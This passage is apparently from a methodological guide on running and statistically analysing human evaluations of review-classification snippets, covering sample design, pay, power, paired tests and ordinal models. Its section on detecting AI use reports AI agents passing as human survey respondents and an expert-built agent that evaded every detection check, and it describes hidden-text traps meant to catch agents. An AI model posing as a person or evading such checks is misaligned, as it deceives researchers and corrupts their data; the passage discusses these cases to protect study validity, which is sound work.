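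Ordinary highlights leave out evidence for the label a participant rejected, but participants could find such evidence when asked, typically marking another 3.5% to 4.8% of the words. Some of it overlapped with their original evidence. For example, "not very interesting" supports a negative label, but the word "interesting" within it supports a positive one.

Nobody in this study classified reviews from another person's highlights, so it doesn't show how much readers' accuracy would change. It also covers only ten reviews and one task. But it shows that "human highlights" can mean anything from a few adjectives to a third of a review. The Movies highlights average 31% of the text, near the top of that range.

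Their length also affected the other conditions, because Jain and colleagues rounded it to the nearest 10% to set the length of their snippets. The same rule would give 10%, 10% and zero for the medians from Sullivan's three groups.

Human highlights are not always the best snippets. On SNLI, readers in the study by Treviso and Martins were 83% accurate with human highlights and 87.5% accurate with the words chosen by one of the extractors. The extractor showed more words (6.4 on average, against 2.8), but the test with highlights was easier because it left out pairs whose sentences neither imply nor contradict each other. Results with models are also mixed. According to *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), replacing the full text with human highlights made a trained model more accurate on MultiRC and less accurate on SNLI.

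A study that uses highlights as a reference should therefore report how people marked them and how long they are, and ideally cut them to the same length as the other snippets. More annotators would help too. Sullivan and colleagues counted how many people marked each word and compared the counts under different instructions. The correlations were between 0.56 and 0.65 with three people per group, and between 0.91 and 0.95 with 18. The Movies test highlights came from two people.

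## How should the study be set up?

Suppose a team has built an extractor for film reviews and wants to know whether people can classify reviews from its snippets. It takes 250 reviews and prepares five versions of each: the extractor's snippet, a rival extractor's snippet, random text of the same length, human highlights cut to that length, and the full review. Three people read each version, which makes 3,750 answers. If each person reads 25 reviews, the team needs 150 readers. (The right numbers depend on how small a difference the team wants to detect.)

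### Choosing reviews and preparing snippets

The Movies test set is too small for this study. It has only 199 reviews, and FRESH's best predictor was at least 94% accurate, so it would have misclassified at most 12 of them. IMDB has 50,000 reviews. If the team's predictor correctly classifies about 90% of the IMDB reviews it wasn't trained on, a random sample of 250 of those reviews would include about 25 misclassified ones, which isn't many for studying how readers respond to the snippet behind a wrong prediction. Shen and colleagues used only correctly classified reviews, so their study had no wrong predictions.

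The team can instead draw 200 reviews at random from those the predictor got right and 50 from those it got wrong. Mistakes are then twice as common in the sample as in the collection, so the results need weights:

human accuracy = 0.9 × (accuracy where the predictor was right) + 0.1 × (accuracy where it was wrong)

If readers scored 85% and 40% on the two groups, the weighted accuracy would be 80.5%, while the raw average would be 76%. The same weights apply to all five versions. Without the weights, the comparison would be unfair to the team's own extractor, because the sample contains extra reviews that were hard for its predictor.

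The team should fix the snippet length before anyone sees a reader's answer. At 20%, a snippet from an average IMDB review is about 46 words. The team should train both extractors at that length, and each prediction should come from exactly the text that people will read.

A program should also check for blank snippets. Shen and colleagues gave readers an "empty input" button, but readers might also have pressed it when a snippet contained only a few stray words they found useless. If the extractor selects nothing, the team can score the snippet as a random guess without paying a reader.

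The study also needs a way to show the gaps between the extracted words. Chang and colleagues replaced each hidden word or punctuation mark with a black block, so their readers could see how long the review was and whether the snippet came from the end, where reviewers often give their verdict. Readers who see a single block before "bad" may also guess that it hides a "not". FRESH's predictor gets none of these clues. Closing the gaps would be worse, though, because "This is bad" would then look like something the reviewer wrote.

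One fixed marker, such as "[…]", hides the length just as well as Shen's random ellipses did, and gives readers nothing to interpret. It should appear at both ends of every snippet, even if the snippet begins with the review's first word.

### Nobody should read the same review twice

Each review in the FRESH study (Jain and colleagues) existed in seven versions. The study's MultiRC instructions told workers who had seen a similar passage before to use only the information in the current one, but people can't reliably do that. Someone who has read the human highlights knows the review's verdict, and will probably recognise the film when a random span from the same review comes up. A correct answer from memory then counts as a success for the random span.

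Suppose readers are right 80% of the time when they see only random spans, but a fifth of the readings come from people who have already seen the highlights and are right 99% of the time. The measured accuracy would be 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 99%, or about 84%. How often this happened in the FRESH study is unknown, but it would tend to shrink the measured difference between good and bad snippets.

Shen and colleagues prevented it with a rotation. They divided their 100 reviews into 20 batches of five and their 200 qualified workers into ten groups. For each batch, a group could take only one task, which contained all five reviews at five different lengths:

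| Groups (LimitedInk / random text) | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Review 4 | Review 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 6 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 / 7 | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 / 8 | 30% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 / 9 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 5 / 10 | 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

A careless worker lowered the scores for all five lengths about equally. But LimitedInk's snippets and the random text went to different groups of workers. If groups 6 to 10, which saw the random text, happened to have better readers, random text would look better than it was.

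The 250-review study can avoid this by rotating the kinds of snippet. The team divides the reviews into five blocks of 50, each with 40 that the predictor got right and ten that it got wrong, and the readers into five groups of 30:

| Readers | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D | Block E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Extractor | Rival | Random | Highlights | Full text |
| Group 2 | Rival | Random | Highlights | Full text | Extractor |
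| Group 3 | Random | Highlights | Full text | Extractor | Rival |
| Group 4 | Highlights | Full text | Extractor | Rival | Random |
| Group 5 | Full text | Extractor | Rival | Random | Highlights |

Each group reads 250 texts, split into ten bundles of 25. A bundle has five reviews from each block, four that the predictor classified correctly and one that it got wrong. Three people read each bundle, each in a different random order, so that no kind of snippet always comes last, when readers are tired.

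Rotation makes recruitment slower. Shen and colleagues kept their tasks open for six days, and only 110 of the 200 qualified workers took part. When someone drops out, the team should find a replacement for the same bundle. For a task like MultiRC, the team has to rotate by passage, because a reader who has seen a passage with one question already knows part of it when they see it with another.

### Wording and ordering the questions

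Shen's screen gave readers inconsistent instructions. One line asked them to guess the sentiment of the original review, and another asked for the sentiment of the "displayed parts". The two can differ, because "The script gives neither of them a reason to care" is plainly negative, but a reader might still suspect that the whole review is favourable. Asking a single question, such as "Did the person who wrote this review like the film overall?", avoids the problem. The team can use the answers to calculate both human accuracy and agreement with the model.

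On the MultiRC screen in the FRESH study, undecided readers still had to choose a label, but they could then give a confidence of 0, described as a random guess. This produces a label for every snippet and shows who was guessing. The team could do the same with a percentage scale whose lowest point, 50%, is marked "I'm guessing", and would then not need a separate "cannot tell" button.

A percentage also avoids a problem with Shen's five-point scale, which made readers use one number to judge both how clear the snippet was and how well it represented the full review. The top level was for text that showed a clear attitude *and* reflected the full review, while the middle level was for text that seemed positive or negative but might not be representative. With a percentage, readers estimate only how likely the chosen label is to be right.

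Separate readers should rate readability, since choosing a label may affect how easy a text feels. Fifty extra readers, ten for each group in the rotation, could give one rating to each of the 1,250 texts without classifying any. If the budget doesn't allow this, participants should choose a label first, then report their confidence, and rate readability on a later screen. That order protects the main measure, though choosing a label may still affect the readability rating.

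For five of the 25 reviews, one for each kind of text, each reader could also type what the reviewer liked or disliked after choosing a label. These answers would show whether readers understood more than the verdict, and would help detect AI use.

### Instructions, practice and a pilot

Chang and colleagues had good reason to warn readers about tricks, because some of their snippets were meant to support the wrong label. But a reader who expects tricks may see "bad" and answer "positive". In the 250-review study, nobody selects text to deceive, so the same warning would be false.

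Readers should still know that a snippet can be misleading. Shen and colleagues point out that hiding 50% to 90% of a review can convey the wrong information, and think that people who use such explanations should be told so explicitly. A neutral version might read:

> You will usually see only part of a review. The hidden text may agree or disagree with the part you see.

Everyone should get the same wording, with no hint about how the parts were chosen.

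The *Trees Lounge* practice examples in Shen's instructions probably made answers more consistent, but they also gave readers some training that people who see a snippet elsewhere won't have had. Two or three examples are enough to explain the task. The team should write them by hand or take them from reviews outside the sample. If it gave feedback on the extractor's own snippets, readers could start to learn which label a snippet signals even when its words don't make that clear.

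Jain and colleagues checked their interface with human highlights. The same check would make a sensible pilot, because if people can't classify a review from good evidence, the instructions or the screen are probably at fault. Ten people could classify highlights and full reviews from outside the sample. Zaidan's annotators all scored at least 92% on full reviews, so a score of 80% would be a reason to look for a problem. The pilot should leave out the extractor's snippets, because the team may otherwise be tempted to keep changing the instructions until its own extractor does well.

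### Recruiting and paying readers

Most of the large snippet studies recruited on Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). A new study will have to recruit readers elsewhere, and nobody can repeat the old studies with the same pool of workers.

Shen and colleagues admitted workers in the United States who had at least 3,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%. They also ran a paid qualification task. Jain and colleagues required only a location in the United States and didn't test anyone's English. Location is a poor substitute for a language test, since it admits some people who read English badly and excludes many who read it well. It would be better to have workers classify four short, complete reviews, including one with a phrase like "not bad at all". Complete reviews are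 better than snippets for this, because screening on snippets would favour readers who happen to respond to the extractor's choices.

Pay on Mechanical Turk was often low. Shen paid workers 20 cents for five reviews, which is $2.40 an hour if each review took a minute. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes relying on the site for full-time work during a serious illness and rejects the idea that workers simply chose low pay.

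A rate of $15 an hour is affordable for a study of this size. At two minutes per answer, the median in the FRESH study, 3,750 answers would take 125 hours and cost $1,875. The readability ratings would add at most $625, assuming each takes no more than two minutes. A session of 25 reviews would last about 50 minutes, so a break halfway would be sensible. The pilot will give a better estimate of the time, particularly for full reviews.

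An ethics board should approve the study before recruitment starts. The consent form has to mention any recording of clicks or typing. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends logging only how participants entered text, such as by typing or pasting, and never sensitive content.

### Did a person do the reading?

Participants who are paid by the task have a reason to use a chatbot, which can classify a film review in seconds. This is a problem in any survey, but it defeats the purpose of this one, because a chatbot may use cues that people miss. It may even have been trained on the review and its rating, since IMDB reviews are public.

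The FRESH and LimitedInk studies came out before ChatGPT, so problems in their data are more likely to come from older causes, such as haste and inattention, than from participants using AI. Several teams have since tried to measure how common AI use is among online participants.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. It suspected AI use if someone copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to detect AI agents, which can fill in a whole survey by themselves. It tried 12 tests on agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that most reliably separated the two. *Are AI chatbots infiltrating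 online survey data?* (Retraction Watch, 2026) describes a third study, which used a detector built by the recruitment company Prolific.

| Study | What counted as suspicious | Mechanical Turk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Copying and pasting, or admitted AI use | 84% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five tests | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% (Qualtrics) |
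| Study reported by Retraction Watch | Text probably not written by a person | 16% | Under 1% (12 companies) |

All three studies found far more suspicious answers on Mechanical Turk. Their percentages differ partly because they measured different things. There are also false alarms. In Zhang's study, 2.4% of in-person participants failed at least one of the five tests, and the rate on Prolific wasn't significantly higher.

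Prolific paid for the third study, and two of its employees co-wrote it. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who had shown that an AI agent could pass as a survey respondent, objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't released the detector. The study's lead author thinks the suspicious answers on Mechanical Turk came mostly from old-fashioned scripts, because those answers were much worse than the ones chatbots gave to the same survey.

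If some answers come from chatbots or scripts that do equally well with good and bad snippets, the measured gap between the snippets shrinks in proportion to the share of those answers. Suppose that share was 41%. FRESH's 27-point lead over random scattered words on film reviews would shrink to 0.59 × 27, or 16 points. With a share of 6%, it would still be 25 points. A chatbot that was nearly always right would raise both scores and a script that clicked at random would lower both, but the gap would be the same.

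Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the debate has mixed up people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that maintain their own accounts on a recruitment platform. They consider the last kind much harder to run, since platforms check identities and track behaviour over time. One of the five authors works for Prolific, a recruitment platform, and another used to advise it, but the distinction is still useful. For a snippet study, the most worrying case is the ordinary one of a real person with a genuine account asking a chatbot for the label.

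This is also the hardest case to detect. Typing patterns were the most effective single test in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but someone who clicks on a label types nothing. Xu and Malkin's signs depend largely on pasted text, but a reader who copies the snippet into a chatbot, sees "negative" and clicks the button pastes nothing into the study. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss people who use AI to help with their own answers.

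The study can apply these methods to the five typed answers. The page can also record when someone copies a snippet, as *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) did in a study where people labelled posts about well-being. Neither measure would detect a reader who photographs the screen with a phone.

Other checks vary in how well they hold up:

- **Instructed answers.** *Whose Assessment of Distress?* put three items that told participants which label to choose in every set of 30 posts, and excluded anyone who failed two. Such items catch careless people, but a chatbot passes them easily.
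- **Easy questions about the text.** These do better than one would expect. Xu and Malkin found that only 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, against 91% of the others, perhaps because they used AI for the typed answers and clicked through the rest. Two short, complete reviews with an unmistakable verdict would serve the same purpose here.
- **Hidden instructions.** Two of Zhang's five effective tests used transparent text that an agent could read but a person couldn't see. A blind participant's screen reader might read it aloud, so failing this test alone shouldn't lead to exclusion.
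- **Asking people not to use AI.** On Prolific, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, which could be chance. But the request also made the Claude agent refuse the survey in all 30 attempts, and it costs nothing.
- **Blocking copy and paste.** This backfired on Mechanical Turk, where 29% of participants gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. It is better to record copying than to prevent it.

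The details of the checks should stay private until the data are in. Zhang and colleagues had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their checks, and the checks never caught it. But the agent cost $6.23 per survey when participants earned $1, so anyone using it at the time would have lost money. That may change as AI gets cheaper.

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, consider live, supervised sessions the strongest form of verification, though an expensive one. The team needs to supervise only a few readers. Ten of the 150, two from each group, could do the task in person or on a video call, which would give 250 answers, 50 for each kind of text. A much larger gap between good and random snippets among these ten than among the unsupervised readers would suggest that many of the unsupervised answers didn't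 come from people reading the text.

### Publishing the plan and the answers

Before recruiting, the team should preregister the study by posting a dated plan in a public registry. The plan should state the main comparison, the sampling weights, how guesses will be treated and the rules for excluding readers. In the study by Vo and colleagues, the way undecided answers were treated affected which method looked better. A team that chose its scoring rule after seeing such results could report whichever result it preferred.

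The exclusion rules should depend only on the checks. Removing readers because they disagreed with the majority, or with the model, would make snippets look clearer than they are.

After the study, the team should remove account names and IP addresses and release every individual answer, with the snippet, the model's prediction, a code for the reader, the confidence, the time taken and any failed checks. Zhang and colleagues posted their anonymised data in a public repository. With similar data from Shen and colleagues, anyone could count how often readers pressed the "empty input" button instead of estimating it from an average and a standard deviation. With data from Jain and colleagues, anyone could check whether their readers made the same mistakes as the model.

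## How many documents and readers are needed, and how should the answers be analysed?

Readers in the FRESH study labelled 92 of 100 film reviews correctly from FRESH spans and 84 from random spans. Another 100 reviews would have given somewhat different totals. A 95% confidence interval gives an idea of how different, and the Wilson interval works well for proportions close to 100%:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

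Here p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of documents and z is 1.96. The interval runs from 85% to 96% for FRESH spans and from 76% to 90% for random spans.

The intervals overlap, but two accuracies can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to test the gap directly. If the two conditions had used different reviews, the gap divided by its standard error would be

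z = (0.92 − 0.84) / √(0.92 × 0.08/100 + 0.84 × 0.16/100) ≈ 1.75

The result falls just short of the z of 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.08). On MultiRC, the difference between 69% and 65% gives a z of about 0.6. If the two kinds of span were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

This is weak evidence that the gaps aren't real, because 100 documents would often miss a real one. A test's power is its probability of detecting a true difference of a given size. If the true accuracies were 92% and 84%, the power with 100 separate reviews per condition would be about 42%. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which would take

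n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.84 × 0.16) / 0.08² ≈ 255

reviews per condition. Detecting a true gap of 69% against 65% would take about 2,200.

Low power also distorts significant results. With 100 separate reviews per condition, a gap has to be at least about 9 points to be significant. If the true gap is 8 points, every significant result exaggerates it.

The FRESH study was typical in size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined rating studies from a 2019 conference on language research. It found that 69% of comparisons used 100 items or fewer and 57% of experiments collected three ratings per item. In its simulations, three workers and 100 items were usually too few to detect a true difference smaller than a fifth of the rating scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

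The sample size needed depends heavily on the task. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), a framework for studies in which people make decisions with the help of explanations, ran the same six conditions on two datasets and estimated that a study would need a sample of 154 for one and 22,395 for the other.

### Comparing snippets from the same documents

All seven conditions in the FRESH study used the same 100 reviews, so there is no need to treat them as separate samples. Some reviews are easy whichever part one reads, and they reveal nothing about which snippet is better. McNemar's test uses only the reviews on which two conditions gave different results. Let b be the number that readers got right only with the FRESH span, and c the number they got right only with the random span. If the two kinds of span are equally good, each of these reviews is as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a coin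 toss. When b is larger than c, the exact p-value is

p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, c)] / 2^(b + c)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m.

An 8-point gap means that b − c = 8, but many splits fit that:

- 12 to 4 gives 2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 65,536, or about 0.08
- 9 to 1 gives 2 × (1 + 10) / 1,024, or about 0.02

The published accuracies set upper limits on b and c but don't determine the actual split. Readers made 8 mistakes with FRESH spans and 16 with random spans, so c can be at most 8 and b at most 16. The table shows the results of the same reasoning for five comparisons between spans or highlights.

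| Comparison | Correct | p with fewest disagreements | p with most disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies: FRESH over random | 92 to 84 | 0.008 (8–0) | 0.15 (16–8) |
| Movies: FRESH over Lei | 92 to 88 | 0.13 (4–0) | 0.50 (12–8) |
| Movies: highlights over FRESH | 99 to 92 | 0.016 (7–0) | 0.04 (8–1) |
| MultiRC: FRESH over random | 69 to 65 | 0.13 (4–0) | 0.71 (35–31) |
| MultiRC: FRESH over Lei | 69 to 57 | 0.0005 (12–0) | 0.20 (43–31) |

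Neither of FRESH's 4-point leads is significant under any split, while the lead of human highlights over FRESH spans is significant under all of them. FRESH's lead over random spans on film reviews is significant only if random spans did better on at most two reviews.

The exact test is also stricter than it needs to be. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends subtracting the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Across 9,595 scenarios with no true difference, the false-alarm rate of this "mid-p" version never exceeded 5%. For the 12–4 split, it lowers the p-value from 0.077 to 0.049. A preregistered plan should therefore name the version of the test.

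Card and colleagues point out that the power of McNemar's test depends on how often the two conditions agree. If they disagree on 10% of reviews, about 120 reviews give 80% power to detect an 8-point gap. If they disagree on 16%, the same power takes about 195 reviews. If mistakes in the two conditions are unrelated, it takes about 260, and pairing has no advantage.

The 250 reviews in the planned study are therefore roughly enough for a gap of 8 points, but not for one of 4. Oversampling the predictor's mistakes costs a little precision, and after weighting, the 250 reviews are worth about 235 random ones. McNemar's test doesn't use weights, so the team could instead calculate a difference for each review: the share of readers who were right with the extractor's snippet minus the share who were right with random text. The standard error of the weighted average difference is

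√(0.9² × s₁²/200 + 0.1² × s₂²/50)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the differences among reviews that the predictor got right and wrong.

MultiRC needs another correction because questions about the same passage aren't independent. A random draw of 100 items from 83 equally represented passages would cover only about 58 of them. A snippet method that suits a passage may do well on several of its questions, so the MultiRC results are probably less certain than they appear in the table.

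### More documents or more readers?

Suppose N documents each have K readers, and let A be the average accuracy. Documents differ in how likely a reader is to get them right, and V is the variance of that likelihood. Leaving aside differences between readers, the squared standard error of the accuracy is

V/N + (A(1 − A) − V) / (NK)

More readers shrink only the second term. With A = 0.8 and V = 0.06, the standard errors are:

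| Documents | Readers for each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 2.5 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.3 points |

Three hundred answers about 300 documents are more informative than 3,000 answers about 100 documents. According to *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli*, adding participants raises statistical power only up to a maximum, which can be low if there are few stimuli (here, documents).

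Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, seem to recommend the opposite. They found that five to ten responses per item were often too few, and that a fixed budget can be better spent on as many as 100 responses per item. But they were simulating judgements such as how toxic a comment is, which have no single right answer, so the researcher has to estimate the range of opinion on each item. A film review in a snippet study already has a known label, so extra readers aren't needed to establish it.

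Three readers per snippet are still useful, because with only one, a team can't measure agreement or tell a bad snippet from a careless reader. If money is short, however, a team comparing accuracies should cut the number of readers per document before cutting the number of documents.

### What a majority vote does

The FRESH accuracies are for the majority vote of three readers. If each reader is independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

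0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Working backwards, the 92% for FRESH spans would correspond to individual readers who are right about 83% of the time.

But readers' answers to the same snippet aren't independent. Suppose that 95% of readers label four-fifths of the snippets correctly, but only 20% correctly label the remaining fifth, which are misleading. The average reader is still right 80% of the time. A majority vote of three readers is right on 99% of the clear snippets and 10% of the misleading ones, or 81.5% overall. Voting removes scattered mistakes but makes shared ones worse, so a voted score alone isn't enough to work out individual accuracy. In practice, a snippet usually has one reader, so individual accuracy is the better main result.

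### Agreement between readers

Jain and colleagues report agreement of over 84% on film reviews. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so part of that figure is what one would expect from chance. The usual correction is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If readers use both labels equally often, 84% agreement becomes (0.84 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.68 after correcting for chance. On the same assumption, MultiRC's 89% becomes 0.78. But if readers choose one label 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and 89% becomes only 0.66.

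These calculations assume that 84% is the share of pairs of readers who agreed. "Agreement" can also mean the average share of readers who sided with the majority, which can't fall below 67% with three readers and two labels. In that case, 84% would mean that all three agreed on only 52% of snippets and pairs agreed 68% of the time, so the corrected value would be 0.36 instead of 0.68. A study should therefore state how it calculated agreement.

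Readability ratings need an agreement measure that treats a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5. *Beyond correlation* (2024) recommends measures of this kind, such as the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha.

### A model with both readers and documents

The 250-review study would produce 750 answers for each kind of text, but they wouldn't be independent, because each reader contributes five of them and each review appears three times. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem with an imaginary taste test of two cat foods, which covers 56 meals but only seven cats.

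A mixed-effects logistic model handles both kinds of repetition. Let p be the probability that a reader labels a review correctly, and let x be 1 for the extractor's snippet and 0 for random text. The simplest version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x + R + D

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. R is higher for better readers, and D is higher for easier reviews. Both are random effects because these readers and reviews are a sample from many possible ones. In the model, each follows a bell curve around zero, and fitting the model estimates how wide that curve is. β₁ is the advantage of the extractor's snippet.

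For a reader and a review with R = D = 0, accuracies of 84% and 92% correspond to odds of 5.25 and 11.5, so β₁ is log(11.5/5.25), or 0.78. The same β₁ produces a larger gain for a weaker reader with R = −1, whose accuracy rises from 66% to 81%, or 15 points instead of 8. After fitting the model, the team should convert the estimates back into average accuracies, which are easier to understand than log odds.

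This version assumes that the extractor improves everyone's log odds by the same amount. Some readers may do better with fluent spans and others with key words, and a snippet may help on one review and mislead on another. The fuller version allows for this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + R₀ + D₀ + (β₁ + R₁ + D₁)x

Barr and colleagues found that leaving out terms like R₁ and D₁ when such differences exist can produce far too many false positives. They recommend including every such term the design allows. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) reply that this full model can reduce statistical power. Both points matter here, because five answers per reader for each kind of text are too few to estimate R₁ well. The team can start with the full model and state in its plan which terms it will drop if the software fails to find a stable solution.

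The model also needs a term for whether the predictor was right, and another that lets the extractor's advantage differ between right and wrong predictions. The team can then combine the two groups with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

Ignoring who gave which answer tends to make results look too certain. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared simulations that did and didn't track raters across items. Tracking them produced higher p-values and, on one dataset, raised the ideal number of raters from 40 to 100.

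Card and colleagues suggest planning the sample size by simulating the study. Researchers assume a true difference and a plausible amount of variation among readers and reviews, generate thousands of artificial datasets, and run the planned analysis on each. The power is the share of datasets that give a significant result in the right direction.

### Readability ratings aren't measurements in equal steps

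Averaging ratings assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Suppose a reader feels the five levels represent 0, 40, 50, 60 and 70 units of ease. One method's snippets get a 1 and a 5, and another's get a 2 and a 3. The first method has the higher average rating, 3 against 2.5, but the lower average ease, 35 against 45. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) also argues that averages can reverse people's true preference. It cites a review in which 31 of 38 papers treated such ratings as equally spaced, and only one gave a reason. Liddell and Kruschke argue in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* that researchers can't reliably detect the problem while treating the ratings as measurements.

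An ordinal model assumes instead that each reader has a continuous impression of how easy the text is, and that four thresholds divide it into five ratings. The probability of a rating of k or lower is

P(rating ≤ k) = Φ(τₖ − βx − R − D)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, τₖ is the threshold between k and k + 1, and the other symbols work as before. The thresholds can be any distance apart. Suppose readers rate random spans 1 in 10% of cases and 5 in 20%. With R and D at zero, a β of 0.5 lowers the share of 1s to about 4% and raises the share of 5s to about 37%.

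Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, simulated rating studies and analysed the ratings as both ordinal and interval data. The ordinal model was always more likely to detect a true difference, and with 50 items it had about as much power as the interval model had with 100. They generated the ratings from an ordinal model, which favoured the ordinal analysis, but such a model describes a five-point scale more realistically than one that allows a rating of 3.7. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial with software for fitting ordinal models.

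The choice of analysis matters most for small differences. If the "±" figures in the FRESH tables are standard deviations across documents, FRESH spans scored only about one standard error higher than random spans for readability on film reviews (3.88 against 3.80), while Lei spans scored about 3.5 standard errors higher than FRESH spans (4.17 against 3.88). Random scattered words, at 2.07, would be rated harder to read than any span under almost any analysis.

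### Guessing bias and confidence

Readers who can't tell the answer may favour one label, which can change their accuracy. In the full MultiRC test set, 57% of items belong to the larger class. Readers who guessed that class 40% of the time, using no information from the text, would be right on 49% of items, and those who guessed it 80% of the time would be right on 54%. That difference is larger than FRESH's 4-point lead over random spans.

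Reporting accuracy separately for each label makes such a preference visible. Researchers can also calculate

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of positive reviews that readers call positive, F is the share of negative reviews that they call positive, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who ignores the text has the same H and F, and so a d′ of zero, however often they answer "positive". When Shen's readers saw half of each review, H was 0.84 with both LimitedInk and random text. If all their mistakes on negative reviews were "positive" answers, F was 0.22 with LimitedInk and 0.37 with random text, which gives a d′ of 1.77 and 1.33. LimitedInk's selections therefore helped readers tell the two kinds of review apart, and didn't merely change which label they preferred.

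Confidence in percent allows a similar check. Readers are well calibrated if they are right on about 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence, 90% of those they give with 90% confidence, and so on. The team can group answers by confidence and compare each group with its accuracy, separately for each kind of snippet. The Brier score summarises the result in one number:

average of (confidence − outcome)²

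The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. A reader who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. One who always reports 90% but is right only 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse. If fluent spans make readers overconfident, average confidence should exceed accuracy by more with fluent spans than with scattered words.

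### Many comparisons

Seven kinds of snippet make 21 possible pairs. If none of them differed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. These tests share data, so the real figure would be somewhat different. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests and requires p to be below 0.0024. FRESH's 27-point lead over random scattered words on film reviews meets this threshold under any possible split, but the lead of human highlights over FRESH spans does not.

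The five kinds of text in the 250-review study make ten possible pairs, but the study doesn't need to correct for all ten if the plan names one main comparison, such as the extractor against random text. For a few secondary comparisons, Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. P-values of 0.004, 0.02 and 0.03 would all pass under Holm's method, but only the first would pass under Bonferroni's.

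### When are two methods equally good?

A non-significant difference doesn't establish that two methods are equally good. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", nearly always because a result wasn't significant. To claim equivalence, researchers first choose a range of differences too small to matter, then check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that range. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the range.

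On MultiRC, the interval for FRESH spans minus random spans runs from −7 to +15 points if the samples are treated as separate. It includes zero but extends well beyond an equivalence margin of, say, 5 points, so the study found neither a difference nor equivalence.

Jain and colleagues write that people do "at least as well" with FRESH's rationales as with those from other methods. This claim is weaker than equivalence, so only the lower end of the interval for the difference in scores matters. For spans from film reviews, the interval for FRESH's score minus the Lei model's runs from −3 to +11 points, which supports the claim if a deficit of up to 5 points is acceptable. For scattered words on MultiRC, FRESH scored 65% and the Lei model 66%, but the interval runs from −12 to +10, so FRESH could be a good deal worse. A paired analysis might narrow both intervals.

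Showing that two methods are equally accurate takes a lot of data. If both have a true accuracy of 90%, a study needs about 620 separate reviews per condition for an 80% chance of showing that they are within 5 points of each other. If both conditions use the same reviews and disagree on 10% of them, it needs about 340. A 10-point margin would require only a quarter as many, but it is too wide, because it could treat a method that makes 20 mistakes in 100 reviews as equivalent to one that makes 10.

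## Do the results hold for harder tasks, other readers and AI readers?

A confidence interval accounts for random variation in which film reviews were sampled, but not for the choice to use film reviews. Six of the seven main snippet studies used English film reviews, and the seventh, by Chang and colleagues, used beer and hotel reviews. Most of the readers were crowd workers, and the rest were students, company employees or the researchers' colleagues.

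Reviews are unusually well suited to snippets because a single phrase can show the reviewer's verdict, anyone who reads English can recognise it, and the reviewer's rating provides the correct answer. People did much worse on MultiRC and SNLI, where the answer depends on how sentences relate to each other. Court cases and medical notes may also need a trained reader, and people may not agree on which posts are abusive.

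### Ten human rights cases

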